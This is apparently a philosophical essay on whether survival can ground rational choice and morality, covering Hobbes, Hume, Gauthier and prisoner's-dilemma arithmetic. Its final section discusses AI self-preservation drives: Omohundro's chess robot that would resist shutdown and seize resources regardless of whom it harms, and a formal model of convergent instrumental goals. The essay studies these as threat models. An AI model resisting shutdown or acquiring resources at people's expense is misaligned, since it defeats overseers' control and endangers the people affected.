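Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, concludes that evolution gives survival strict (lexicographic) priority over growth. The paper compares a population that never risks extinction with one that accepts some risk of it in return for faster growth. If the risk is 1 per cent in each generation, the second population has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500 generations, however fast it grows. But this priority applies to the survival of the population rather than of any individual, and a parent who dies for her children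 may help the population last.

### Finite weight

Economists usually give survival a finite weight. According to *Life and Death Choices*, they look at what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in the probability of death. If each person in a town would pay $500 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, by this measure they value a life at $5 million. This doesn't mean any of them would agree to die for $5 million. The essay also describes a hypothetical benefactor who offers $10 billion to a person's estate if he gives up his life. A person who accepted would be putting a finite price on certain death.

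Some theorists think this approach handles disasters badly. Chanel and Chichilnisky want a theory of choice that is more sensitive to rare events, including catastrophes that threaten many lives. But people must make some trade-offs between survival and other things if they are to do anything besides protect themselves.

If survival has finite weight, the agent can sensibly cross the road, listen to music and take a small risk to reconnect the stranger's cable. But then things other than survival count in their own right, and an ethics based on survival can't determine how much they count. If she values money only because it buys food and medicine, her choice between money and safety is a choice between two ways of staying alive, but that doesn't explain why anyone would risk her life for a friend.

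An agent can value things other than survival without having any moral values. She satisfies every axiom even if she weighs her survival against her pleasure and gives strangers no weight.

### An agent that values only survival

If survival were the only value, the difficulties of weighing it against other values would disappear. Karni and Schmeidler's (1986) work on choice under risk makes this possibility more interesting. In *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, as Sinn summarises it, they derived expected utility from the goal of maximising life expectancy together with a principle of self-preservation.

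A simple case shows the connection. Suppose that a gamble gives the agent a full tank of fuel with probability 0.7 and half a tank with probability 0.3. With a full tank she has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the month, and with half a tank a 50 per cent chance. Her overall chance is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

This is the expected utility formula, with her chance of survival as the utility of each outcome. If she always picks the gamble with the highest total, her choices will satisfy both independence and continuity.

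So an agent devoted to her own survival can be consistent. But the same reasoning applies to other goals. A collector who maximises the expected number of stamps in his album also obeys the axioms, and that doesn't show that stamps are the highest value. The survival-maximiser will still unplug the stranger to cut her own risk by one in a billion, just as the agent with strict priority does. Consistency therefore doesn't rule out sacrificing the stranger, and the case against sacrificing him can't rest on the continuity axiom.

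The connection between survival and expected utility also depends on what is supposed to survive. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) reports that a simple model of how attitudes to risk evolved leads to expected utility, while a more general model leads to preferences that depend on how others fare. Okasha argues that evolution fits better with theories that weaken the independence axiom.

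The economist Maurice Allais found a famous violation of that axiom. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each option, so independence requires them to choose the same way both times. *An evolutionary explanation of the Allais paradox* (2022) derives this pattern from the goal of maximising the probability of having descendants forever. That goal concerns a line of descendants, so the result doesn't contradict Karni and Schmeidler. But anyone who hopes to derive rational choice from "survival" must first say whether they mean the survival of a person or of her lineage.

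### People who put something above survival

The agent who goes down to the flooded cellar risks her own life to save the stranger's. A martyr's death may not save anyone. Thomas More could have lived if he had sworn an oath that went against his conscience, but he refused and was executed in 1535. A prisoner may refuse to save her own life by helping to torture other prisoners. A patient with an incurable illness may decline a ventilator that would give her another month of pain.

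The rescuer, More and the prisoner can all agree that staying alive would be good for them, but they think something else matters more. The patient may think another month would contain nothing good for her. If she is right, survival isn't always good, let alone the highest good.

A defender of survival could say that these people are all mistaken, like a smoker who values her health. But the smoker often wishes she could stop, or underestimates the danger, while the rescuer may know the risk exactly and be glad afterwards that she took it. The only reason to call the rescuer mistaken is that survival outranks everything else, which is the claim her case puts in doubt.

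In "The Ethics of Emergencies" Rand allowed that a person might die to save someone he loves, because life without that person could be unbearable to him. She thought he should take a risk for a stranger only when the danger to himself was minimal. This view is more humane than giving survival strict priority, but survival alone can't support it. Whether a life is bearable depends on what it contains, and if a stranger's life counts for nothing, even a minimal risk is too much to take for him.

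### Survival as a certain kind of being

Rand's standard of survival "qua man" offers another way to explain these cases. If survival means continuing to live as a rational and honest person, More had already lost it once he could stay alive only by swearing falsely. Huemer objected that this changes the subject. It also fails to explain why More chose death. Execution would end his survival as an honest man just as perjury would, so this standard gave him no reason to prefer execution.

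The same is true of more literal degradation. Suppose a drug would permanently erase the agent's memory and character. She could reasonably say that whoever woke up afterwards would not be her. That gives her no reason either to take the drug or to prefer death to it.

A gangster who would rather die than live as an informer can also claim to be preserving himself as a man of honour. Rand would say that loyalty to a gang isn't part of the life proper to a rational being. She may well be right, but we can't establish that from the value of survival alone.

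### Nietzsche's objection

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that self-preservation was not even the basic drive of living things. In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he claimed that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, which he called the will to power, and that self-preservation is only one of the most frequent indirect results. He also warned against assuming more purposes in nature than we need, and thought the drive for self-preservation was one of these unnecessary assumptions, which he blamed on Spinoza.

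Much of the behavior that keeps an animal alive doesn't aim at survival. As Sinn observes, we eat because we are hungry and avoid pain because it hurts, without thinking about our energy reserves or our joints. Robson explains why evolution might work through such intermediate goals. An animal that judged its choices by how many offspring they produced would have too few offspring to learn much from them, whereas it can learn from every meal. Judging choices by survival would be even harder, because an animal can't learn from its own death.

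But hunger, thirst and tiredness look like separate drives, and there is little reason to think they are all forms of a will to discharge strength. A hibernating bear conserves its strength for months. Nietzsche could reply that it is saving strength to discharge later, but if saving and spending both count as evidence for the will to power, it is hard to see what would count against it. Calling survival a "result" is also misleading, since hunger evolved partly because it kept animals alive long enough to breed.

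Living things can preserve themselves without aiming to, so Nietzsche doesn't refute the claim that they do. His objection is more effective against the claim that survival is everyone's highest aim. An animal moved by hunger, fear and attachment to its young need not have any aim that ranks above these. We also can't infer what we should use a desire for from why it evolved. Sinn mentions sex with contraceptives as behaviour that no longer serves the reproductive function of the desire behind it. The couple aren't mistaken about what they want, and neither is a mother who risks her life for her child, whatever function her attachment served for her ancestors.

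### Does reason require the desire to live?

Thomas Hobbes's view could survive these objections, because reason might require people to put their lives first even if they sometimes want other things more. In *De Cive* he compared a man's avoidance of death to a stone's falling downwards, but in *Leviathan* (1651) he remarked that most men would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. This is a problem for his theory because he also held that people call "good" whatever they desire. A duellist who wants honour more than life can therefore ask why he should follow Hobbes's laws of nature, the rules of reason that forbid a man to destroy his own life.

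According to the Hobbes scholar Bernard Gert, reason in Hobbes has its own goal of avoiding death, besides finding the means to whatever a person wants. On this reading, the duellist is irrational. But he can still ask why reason should have that goal, and saying that Hobbes defined it that way does not answer the question.

Another defence keeps the link between goodness and desire but counts a desire only if the person still has it when it is satisfied. A dead duellist has no desires, so glory after his death can do him no good. Hobbes observed that people enjoy imagining their future fame, but the enjoyment ends when they die. This is a reasonable argument against dying for a reputation, but a much weaker one against a duellist who can't bear to live in disgrace. If he expects the years ahead to frustrate nearly everything he wants, avoiding them may be better for him by the same measure.

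This theory also has an odd consequence for ordinary prudence. A father buys life insurance so that his children will have money after he dies, but on this theory the policy is good for him only in so far as it gives him peace of mind now. Even if that is true, the purchase isn't irrational, because he bought the policy for them. The same reasoning applies to the rescuer in the cellar. To call her irrational, a defender would have to assume that a person has reason to pursue only her own good. That assumption is egoism, the view that self-preservation was meant to support.

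Abizadeh (2018), in *Hobbes and the Two Faces of Ethics*, argues that self-preservation in Hobbes's ethics concerns a life worth living and is not the same as survival. Hobbes lends this reading some support in *De Homine*, where he called death the greatest of evils but admitted that the pains of life could lead people to count it among the goods. This reading makes Hobbes more plausible about the dying patient, but he then needs an account of what makes a life worth living, which survival can't provide.

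### The soldier and the condemned man

Hobbes thought that even a justly condemned man may resist his executioners. In *Leviathan* he argued that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, because a man will risk death by resisting rather than accept certain death by submitting. Governments recognize this, he noted, when they send armed guards to take criminals to their execution. He also held that a subject may refuse an order to kill or wound himself, or to go without food or medicine.

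Hobbes's view gives self-preservation real authority, but it has a troubling consequence. Even if the condemned man has murdered someone and the guard is doing his job fairly, Hobbes gives the prisoner no reason not to kill the guard if that is his only chance of escape. A person who thinks the guard has a claim to his own life will want to say that the prisoner wrongs him.

Soldiers were a harder case for Hobbes. He allowed a frightened man to refuse to fight if he found an adequate substitute, and he said that soldiers who run from battle out of fear act dishonourably but not unjustly. But he thought that a man who had enlisted could no longer plead a timid nature, and that everyone able to bear arms must fight when the defence of the state requires them all. He could say that a soldier promises to face a danger, while a condemned man faces certain death. But that reply would mean he didn't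 give survival strict priority, because if he had, no soldier could bind himself to accept even a small risk that he could avoid by running.

Hobbes needs soldiers to stay and fight because an army that was free to run away would protect nobody, and each soldier is safer in a state with a reliable army. But a soldier benefits from that safety only if he lives, and when his side is losing and the state most needs him to stay, running may be his best chance of survival.

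## What rules would self-preserving equals accept?

Defenders of the contract view must show that self-interested agents would agree to limit what they do to one another, and that they would respect those limits even when they could gain by breaking them. The first does not guarantee the second. A soldier, for example, has good reason to want an army that stays and fights, but often has a stronger reason to run away himself. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes tried to establish both claims, starting from people who are roughly equal and want to stay alive.

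### From equality to war

Hobbes begins with people who have no government. He calls them equal in the sense that the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining forces with others in the same danger, not in the sense that they have equal worth. He thinks nobody has a lasting advantage in cleverness either, since practical judgement comes from experience, which everyone acquires with time. He adds drily that wisdom seems to be equally distributed, since almost everyone is content with his own share.

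Equal abilities give people equal hopes, so when two of them want something they can't both have, they become enemies. Hobbes lists three causes of quarrel: competition, distrust (he calls it "diffidence") and glory, which leads people to fight over a word or a smile. Distrust matters most here, because it can make enemies of people who would rather live in peace.

Suppose each occupant of the building with the generator would be content with half the fuel. The agent doesn't know this about the stranger. He may want a reserve in case the truck is late, and if he does, he could unplug her while she sleeps. Her safest course may be to unplug him first. But he can follow this reasoning as well as she can, which gives him a reason to act even sooner. Hobbes calls striking first "anticipation", and thinks people in this condition have no more reasonable way to protect themselves. A few people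 who enjoy conquest make the danger worse, since nobody can hold out against them for long by defence alone.

This counts as war even while nobody is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days and not a single shower. Nobody plants or builds much, because somebody else will probably take the results. Hobbes reminded readers who found this too gloomy that they locked their doors at night, and their chests against their own servants and children, in a country with laws and armed officers. He didn't believe the whole world had ever lived this way, but he thought civil war showed what life without government would be like.

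### The right to everything and the laws of nature

Without a government, each person has what Hobbes calls the right of nature, the liberty to do whatever she judges best for preserving her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains how this limited right becomes unlimited in practice. The right covers only what she sincerely thinks she needs to survive, but she might need almost anything, and she is the only judge. Hobbes concludes that everyone has a right to everything, even another person's body.

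Worsnip explains in *Hobbes and normative egoism* that a right in this weak sense is only the absence of an obligation and places no duty on anyone else. The agent has a right to pull out the stranger's cable, and the stranger has a right to stop her. These rights don't contradict each other, even though the two will fight.

The laws of nature, by contrast, state what a person must do to preserve her life. Hobbes's first law is to seek peace as far as she can hope to get it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. Nobody is safe while everyone keeps a right to everything, so the second law is to give up that right when others will do the same, and to be content with as much liberty against them as she would allow them against her. The condition that others do the same is essential, because someone who gave up the right alone would make herself prey.

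The third law requires people to keep their covenants, which are agreements in which at least one side has to trust the other to perform later. Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant. Since nobody has made one in the state of nature, nothing there is unjust.

He adds more than a dozen other laws. They require gratitude for gifts and pardon for those who repent, and they forbid cruelty and displays of contempt. Several apply almost directly to the generator. People should use in common what they can't divide, and if there isn't enough for everyone to use freely, each person with a right to it should get an equal share. If they can't divide or share something, they should take turns or draw lots. So the two occupants should have five days of fuel each, and if the generator could run only one ventilator, they should draw lots for it. Neither may judge their own dispute. Hobbes defends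 this equality on practical grounds. He argues that even if nature had made people unequal, they think themselves equal and won't make peace except on equal terms.

Equals might also agree to help each other. Suppose one of their two cables is certain to come loose in the flooded cellar, and each occupant is equally likely to be the victim. Going down to reconnect the cable always saves the victim but kills the rescuer one time in ten. If neither will go down, each faces a 50 per cent chance of death, which falls to 5 per cent if they promise to rescue each other and both keep their word. An agent who cares only about her own survival therefore has a strong reason to exchange promises.

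### Why promises need a sword

Once a cable has come loose, though, the occupant who is still connected gains nothing from going down. He has already benefited from the agreement, and keeping it now can only leave him worse off. The same difficulty arises in any bargain where one side performs first. Hobbes held that in the state of nature any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void, and that whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy".

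Hobbes's solution is a power strong enough to punish anyone who breaks a covenant by more than they could expect to gain from breaking it. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote. People create this power by agreeing with one another to hand over their right to govern themselves to one person or assembly, the sovereign.

This looks circular, since they apparently can't make a valid covenant to create a sovereign without already having one. Worsnip replies that the covenant to leave the state of nature is an exception, because it creates the conditions for its own enforcement. That is reasonable once enough people have obeyed the sovereign to make his threats believable, but some people have to obey him before that point.

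Hobbes says that until the laws of nature are enforced, they oblige people to want everyone to follow them, but not always to act on them. A person who kept every promise where nobody else did would ruin herself. Someone who has good assurance that others will keep the laws, but still breaks them, is seeking war.

### Does Hobbes base duty on self-interest?

On the reading so far, each law of nature is advice on how to stay alive. Lloyd (2021), in *Interpreting Hobbes's Moral Theory*, rejects this reading and argues that Hobbes bases morality on a principle of reciprocity, which holds that it is contrary to reason to do what one would blame others for doing. She derives even the right of nature from this principle. A person would think it unreasonable of others to blame her for doing what she believes necessary to save her life, so she must not blame them for doing what they believe necessary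 to save theirs.

Lloyd's best argument shows a problem with the self-interested reading. Peace requires many people to keep the laws of nature, but it doesn't depend on any particular person doing so. Every peaceful country contains ingrates and promise-breakers, and many of them suffer nothing for it. So we can't tell the agent that she must keep her promises because war will break out if she doesn't. "He is just not that important," Lloyd writes of such a person. She thinks the reason must come from what the agent demands of others. The agent needs the people around her to keep the laws and would blame them if they didn't, so she must keep the laws too.

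Worsnip objects that Lloyd's principle applies even in the state of nature, though it demands less there, whereas Hobbes says that notions of right and wrong have no place there. He also thinks she can't explain why Hobbes defined the laws of nature by what preserves the agent. On his own compromise reading, people make the covenant for purely selfish reasons, but once they have made it, they are obliged to keep it even when doing so is against their interests. Worsnip doesn't try to explain how a covenant could have this effect, and he allows that Hobbes may have had no explanation.

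Other critics accept that Hobbes relied on reason but disagree with Lloyd about how he did so. *Reason and Reciprocity in Hobbes's Political Philosophy* (2010) argues that Hobbes's basic principle is to treat similar cases similarly, while *Taking Hobbes at His Word* (2010) explains obligation by a person's assent. In a review of Lloyd's *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes*, Matthew Noah Smith raises the philosophical question of why someone should obey the laws of nature, even if they follow from what it is to be rational.

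If Lloyd is right, Hobbes didn't ground morality in self-preservation, and his argument is closer to the generalisation argument than to the contract view. Hobbes's text supports each reading in places. But whichever reading is correct, a contract theorist who starts from self-preservation can't use Lloyd's answer, because that theorist needs a selfish reason for one unimportant person to keep her word.

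### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this difficulty precise. Suppose two neighbours agree to exchange supplies once. Each can keep the bargain or cheat, and neither knows what the other will do. The numbers are the days of fuel each gains, with hers first.

| | He keeps the bargain | He cheats |
|---|---|---|
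| **She keeps the bargain** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **She cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If he keeps the bargain, she gets 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If he cheats, she gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping it. So she does better by cheating whatever he does, and the same is true of him. If they both reason this way, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the bargain. Neither has made a mistake about what serves their own interests.

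The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars disagree about whether Hobbes's war is a prisoner's dilemma. People might instead fight because they are short-sighted, or because pride and envy overrule their calmer judgement. Distrust between two people who prefer peace also has a different structure. If cheating an honest partner brought only 2 days of fuel, each neighbour would want to keep the bargain as long as the other did, so they would need only assurance. Assurance doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because even if she is certain that he will keep his word, she gains 2 more days of fuel by cheating him.

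The sovereign solves the problem by punishing cheats. If he takes more than 2 days of fuel from anyone who cheats, each neighbour does better by keeping the bargain, whatever the other does. But if he catches only one cheat in ten, he has to take more than 20 days of fuel from each, and if he never catches any, no penalty is large enough.

### Meeting again

Neighbours can sometimes manage without a sovereign because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that after each exchange there is a chance *w* that they will have another. He keeps the bargain until she cheats, and after that he cheats her every time. If she always keeps the bargain, her expected total is

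3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

If she cheats at once, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later exchange, because he will no longer cooperate and her best reply is to go on cheating. Her expected total is

5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Keeping the bargain is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, so *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the chance of another exchange is 0.8, she can expect 15 days of fuel from honesty and 9 from cheating. If it is 0.2, she can expect 3.75 from honesty and 5.25 from cheating.

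This gives an agent who cares only about herself a reason to keep her word even without a sovereign. It doesn't guarantee that she will, because two neighbours who each expect the other to cheat have no reason to start cooperating. Her reason also depends on not knowing which exchange will be the last. If both neighbours know that they will never meet after the tenth, each will cheat in that one, because nobody can punish them for it. Then neither has anything to lose by cheating in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, back to the first.

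The threshold rises when cheating is hard to detect. Suppose he notices a particular act of cheating with probability *d*, and otherwise blames his loss on a leaking tank. Honesty is then in her interest only if *w* is at least 1/(1 + *d*). If he has a one in four chance of noticing, the chance of meeting again must be at least 0.8. If he has no chance of noticing, she has no more reason to be honest than to cheat, even if they are certain to meet again.

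Killing is a special case, because a dead partner can't retaliate by refusing to cooperate next week. The agent in the building may not need the stranger's cooperation, since his death would leave her with all the fuel. If he is her equal, trying to kill him is dangerous, because he might wake up and pull out her cable. Once he is dead, only other people can punish her. Repeated dealings between two people therefore protect their property better than their lives. To protect their lives, they need a government or allies who will avenge them.

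### The Foole and the sensible knave

Hobbes knew that even a strong sovereign can't watch everyone, and he had a character called the Foole raise the obvious objection. The Foole admits that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them. But since reason tells everyone to seek his own good, he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially if it would put the wrongdoer beyond other people's power. One of Hobbes's examples is an heir who kills his father to take the crown.

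Hobbes limits the question to people whose partner has already performed, or who live under a power that can make the partner perform. He excludes promises made without that security because they aren't valid covenants. Within these limits, he says, breaking a covenant is foolish even if it happens to turn out well, because luck doesn't make a reckless choice reasonable. Nobody can survive the war of all against all without allies, and someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join a group only if its members misjudge him. He can't count on that mistake, and if they see through him, they will throw him out and he will die without their help.

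Hobbes is right that most opportunities to cheat aren't worth the risk of losing one's place in the only group that can offer protection. Suppose a hidden breach would raise an agent's chance of surviving the winter by one percentage point, but being caught and driven out by her companions would lower it by fifty points. The breach improves her chance of survival only if the probability of being caught is less than one in 51, and people who are tempted often underestimate such risks.

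But a careful Foole doesn't announce his opinion of promises, and he waits until the risk is low enough. Lloyd also points out that exposure doesn't usually mean death. In an ordinary society, a promise-breaker might pay a fine or go to jail, but more often suffers no consequences. A defender could say that any risk of losing one's allies is too much, and Worsnip notes that the philosopher Gregory Kavka read Hobbes as extremely averse to risk. But keeping a promise can be dangerous too, and an agent who always put avoiding danger first would break her word whenever keeping it was riskier.

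Worsnip defends Hobbes differently. When Hobbes says that breaking covenants "tends" to a person's destruction, Worsnip takes him to mean that it would destroy her if others did the same to her, whether or not they are likely to. This explains why Hobbes says that someone who breaks the laws of nature is seeking her own destruction even when she can count on others to keep them. But the Foole can accept this reading and still ask why he should care what would happen if others did the same, when he knows they won't. Worsnip himself says that a rule based on what would happen if everyone followed it needs support from outside egoism, such as a duty to play fair.

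David Hume imagined a more moderate opponent in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" thinks that honesty is a good general rule with many exceptions, and that a wise person follows the rule but takes advantage of the exceptions. The knave wants to keep a lost purse when nobody is looking, not to gain a kingdom, and he knows that keeping the purse won't bring down society.

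Hume admitted that it would be difficult to find an answer that satisfied someone who felt the need of one. He observed that knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation often give in to a larger temptation and ruin themselves, but this gives only knaves who lack self-control a reason not to cheat. He also said that an honest person values peace of mind and a clear conscience more than anything she could gain by cheating. This is true of honest people, but cheating would trouble their conscience because they already care about honesty. Guilt doesn't threaten the survival of someone who cares only about surviving, if she feels guilty at all.

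### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asks what sort of person it is in one's interest to be. He thought the Foole and the knave were wrong to ask instead whether a particular act of cheating would benefit them. Gauthier wanted to defend morality as a rational and impartial limit on the pursuit of one's own interests, which was difficult because economists identify being rational with maximising those interests. He started from the observation that when everyone tries to do this directly, as in the prisoner's dilemma, they often end up with less than they could all have had.

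He distinguishes two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever will benefit her most, given what others will do. A constrained maximiser keeps fair and mutually beneficial bargains with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. She won't cooperate with people she expects to cheat her.

If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, it would clearly be better to be constrained. Two constrained people would each get 3 days of fuel from the exchange, while a straightforward maximiser would never get more than 1, because nobody would trust her. If nobody could see anyone's disposition, it would be better to be straightforward. Gauthier thought that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Whether constraint pays then depends on three numbers:

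- *p* is the chance that two constrained people who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that, when a constrained person meets a straightforward one, she fails to see through him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.
- *r* is the proportion of constrained people in the population.

In all other meetings nobody cooperates, and each person gets 1. With the payoffs in the table, a constrained person can expect

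1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*,

because she gains 2 when she meets someone she can cooperate with and loses 1 when someone exploits her. A straightforward person can expect

1 + 4*rq*,

because he gains 4 from each person he exploits. Constraint pays better when

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

This is a special case of Gauthier's own condition. He sets the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and for being exploited at 0, and writes *u*′ for the payoff when nobody cooperates and *u*″ for the payoff when both do. In those terms constraint pays when

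*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

Dividing the payoffs in the table by 5 gives *u*′ = 0.2 and *u*″ = 0.6, and the condition reduces to the simpler one above.

Suppose that half the population is constrained. Constrained people cooperate in 60 per cent of their meetings with each other and are exploited in 20 per cent of their meetings with straightforward people. Then *p*/*q* is 3, above the required 2.5, and a constrained person can expect 1.5 days of fuel from a meeting, compared with 1.4 for a straightforward person. If the rate of exploitation rises to 30 per cent, the constrained person's expected gain falls to 1.45 days and the straightforward person's rises to 1.6, so straightforward people do better.

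How many people are constrained matters as much as the skill. If only one person in ten is constrained, *p*/*q* has to be above 6.5. With the original rates of 60 and 20 per cent, a constrained person could expect only 0.94, less than she would get by never cooperating. Someone surrounded by cheats therefore has no selfish reason to be the first to become trustworthy.

Gauthier's answer also covers the exchange of promises about the cellar. A constrained maximiser may find that, through bad luck, she would have done better not to make a bargain. Gauthier holds that she will keep it anyway, because it was worth making given what she could expect at the time. On this view, she will go down to the cellar if the stranger's cable comes loose.

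### Is it enough to seem trustworthy?

The knave can reply that the benefits of cooperation go to people others *believe* to be constrained, so it would be better still to seem constrained and cheat whenever it was safe.

Gauthier replies that translucent people can't reliably keep up this appearance. The best way to look trustworthy is to be trustworthy, and constrained people have good reason to learn to spot those who aren't, because their own benefits depend on it. This is plausible in a village or a long partnership, where a person who is always watching for a safe chance to cheat would have to hide it for years and would probably let something slip.

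The argument is less convincing for an unusually good liar. Gauthier's condition uses averages for the whole population, but each person needs to know how well she can deceive. Suppose that half the population is constrained, as before, but that a gifted deceiver exploits constrained people in 60 per cent of her meetings with them. She can expect 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.2 days of fuel from a meeting, compared with 1.5 for an honest person. She may be rare, and if many people were like her, there would soon be few constrained people left to exploit, but she has no reason to stop just because most people would do badly as cheats.

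Another problem is how anyone acquires the disposition. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier doesn't explain how people internalise it. A selfish agent may see that she would benefit from being someone who keeps her word, but she can't simply decide to feel bound tomorrow by a promise she would then gain by breaking. Parents and habit can produce such a disposition, but then she keeps her word because of how she grew up, and the usual benefits of doing so may explain why parents teach it.

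Even if she could choose her disposition, the advantage of having it might not make each act that follows from it rational. Suppose the stranger has convinced the agent that he will smash the generator if she touches his cable. Being disposed to carry out this threat benefits him, because it will probably keep her away. But if she touches the cable anyway and he is still connected, smashing the generator will kill them both. At that point he has every reason not to do it, however useful the disposition was. Similarly, the knave can say that it was useful to be someone who would keep a promise, but that it is useful to break it now that the other side has performed.

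A defender can answer that promises differ from threats, because keeping a fair bargain leaves both sides better off than if they had never made it, while carrying out a failed threat leaves both worse off. This is a good reason to prefer a world of promise-keepers, but it doesn't give a selfish agent a reason to keep this promise once she has received her share, because she would then do better by breaking it. In 2013 Gauthier himself replaced constrained maximisation with what he called Pareto optimisation. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, so an agent who aims at such outcomes no longer considers only her own gain.

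### What equals can count on

In the equal stranger's case, the contract view gives each occupant a real reason to keep a rule against touching the other's cable, because she would be safer under it. But the strength of that reason depends on how likely she is to need the stranger's trust. Her promise to share the fuel is firm while she expects to need it and weaker on the last night before the truck arrives, although he has done nothing to lose his claim. In the undetectable betrayal case, Gauthier can give her a reason to have become someone who wouldn't take the extra fuel, but he can give her little reason to leave it if she hasn't become such a person.

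The authority is also uncertain if the two have only just arrived and have never spoken. A contract theorist can say they would have agreed to share. The benefit to both is a good reason to make an agreement, but it doesn't by itself bind them as if they had made one.

The rules are close to ordinary morality in content. Equals would forbid killing, theft and betrayal, share scarce goods evenly and promise to help one another in emergencies. But Hobbes allows two exceptions that many people would reject. He permits people to attack first when they have no assurance about each other, and he holds that a man who promises a robber money to save his own life must pay it unless the civil law releases him. Both follow from treating valid agreement as the source of obligation.

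The rules cover only those who can take part in the bargain. Hobbes says that people can't make covenants with animals, because animals don't understand speech and so can't accept or transfer a right. His argument for equal terms also relies on each person's power to refuse worse ones, so it doesn't yet support equal terms for anyone who lacks that power.

The test of right reason is whether breaking a rule wrongs the victim, and Hobbes does better on it than one might expect because he distinguishes injury from damage. If a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant keeps it, the stranger suffers the damage, but the servant injures the master, whom he promised to obey. So when the agent breaks her promise to share the fuel with the stranger, Hobbes can say that she wrongs him in particular, and not merely that she acts imprudently. But this depends on the promise.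 If she had unplugged him before they made any agreement, he would have lost his life, but on Hobbes's account she would have done him no injury.

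## What happens to those who are weaker or no longer useful?

A contract protects a stranger from an agent who cares only about her own survival because he can refuse to deal with her, retaliate if she cheats him, and repay her if she doesn't. Someone who has lost these powers, or never had them, has nothing to bargain with, so he matters to her only as a help or a threat.

The agent ranks her options by her chance of surviving under each. She can trade with the stranger, leave him alone, or unplug him and use his fuel. His death affects the ranking only if it changes that chance. Even a stranger who can neither help nor harm her isn't safe, because he is burning fuel that she could use.

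None of this requires malice. A person who hated the stranger would give his interests weight, though in the wrong direction, and might spend fuel to make him suffer. The agent would not spend any fuel on that. While he is repairing the generator, she may nurse him devotedly, and someone who saw her only then would think she was his friend.

### A robot that plays chess

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Omohundro explained how an agent could come to treat others this way although nobody intended it. He considers a robot built only to play chess. It needs no instruction to protect itself. It can't play chess once it is switched off, so by its own standard almost anything that prevents this is better than letting it happen. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and energy, which could let it play more chess or play it better. The goal of playing chess doesn't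 include avoiding losses to other people, and in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro adds that such a system has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting these resources.

He thinks the same is true of almost any goal, because almost all goals are easier to achieve with more resources and impossible to pursue after destruction. There are exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers deliberately counteract them. But other values can outweigh a drive. The chess robot is dangerous because it values only chess. A robot that also valued people's lives would still have a reason to take the stranger's fuel, but the stranger's death could outweigh that reason.

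Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that an algorithm's goals have no meaning outside its search space, the set of possibilities within which its designers defined those goals. A chess program chooses among legal moves, and guarding the power switch isn't one of them, however fast the program computes. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro is writing about systems that choose among actions in the world and can predict how those actions will affect the systems themselves. The objection therefore limits his argument to such systems, which include the occupant of the building.

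### Survival as a means and as an end

The chess robot tries to keep running only because this helps it play chess. Chin (2026) argues more generally in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that an AI system may resist shutdown without wanting to live, because it can't finish its task when it is off. Hobbes's people, by contrast, want to survive whatever else they want.

An agent that seeks survival only as a means should give it up when survival no longer serves its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AI systems with the same goal, where the weaker may conclude that it should destroy itself so that the stronger can take control. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would never agree to this. It would also always want more resources, because a larger reserve could help it go on existing, while a robot that only has to play a single game has little use for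 a second month's fuel.

More importantly for the stranger, an agent that seeks survival as a means can also care about him. A doctor may look after her health so that she can go on treating her patients, so she has as good a reason to guard her cable as the chess robot has. But killing a patient for his fuel would usually defeat her purpose in staying alive. An agent whose only end is its own survival has no such purpose, so it is bound to take the resource view. An agent that seeks survival as a means will take a similar view of other people only if its end leaves them out, as chess does.

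### What a powerful agent leaves alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent resources that it can spend on actions in any of them. Some actions use resources up and others yield more. The agent chooses the plan that leads to the final state it values most, and the value of that state is the sum of the values of the regions:

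*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

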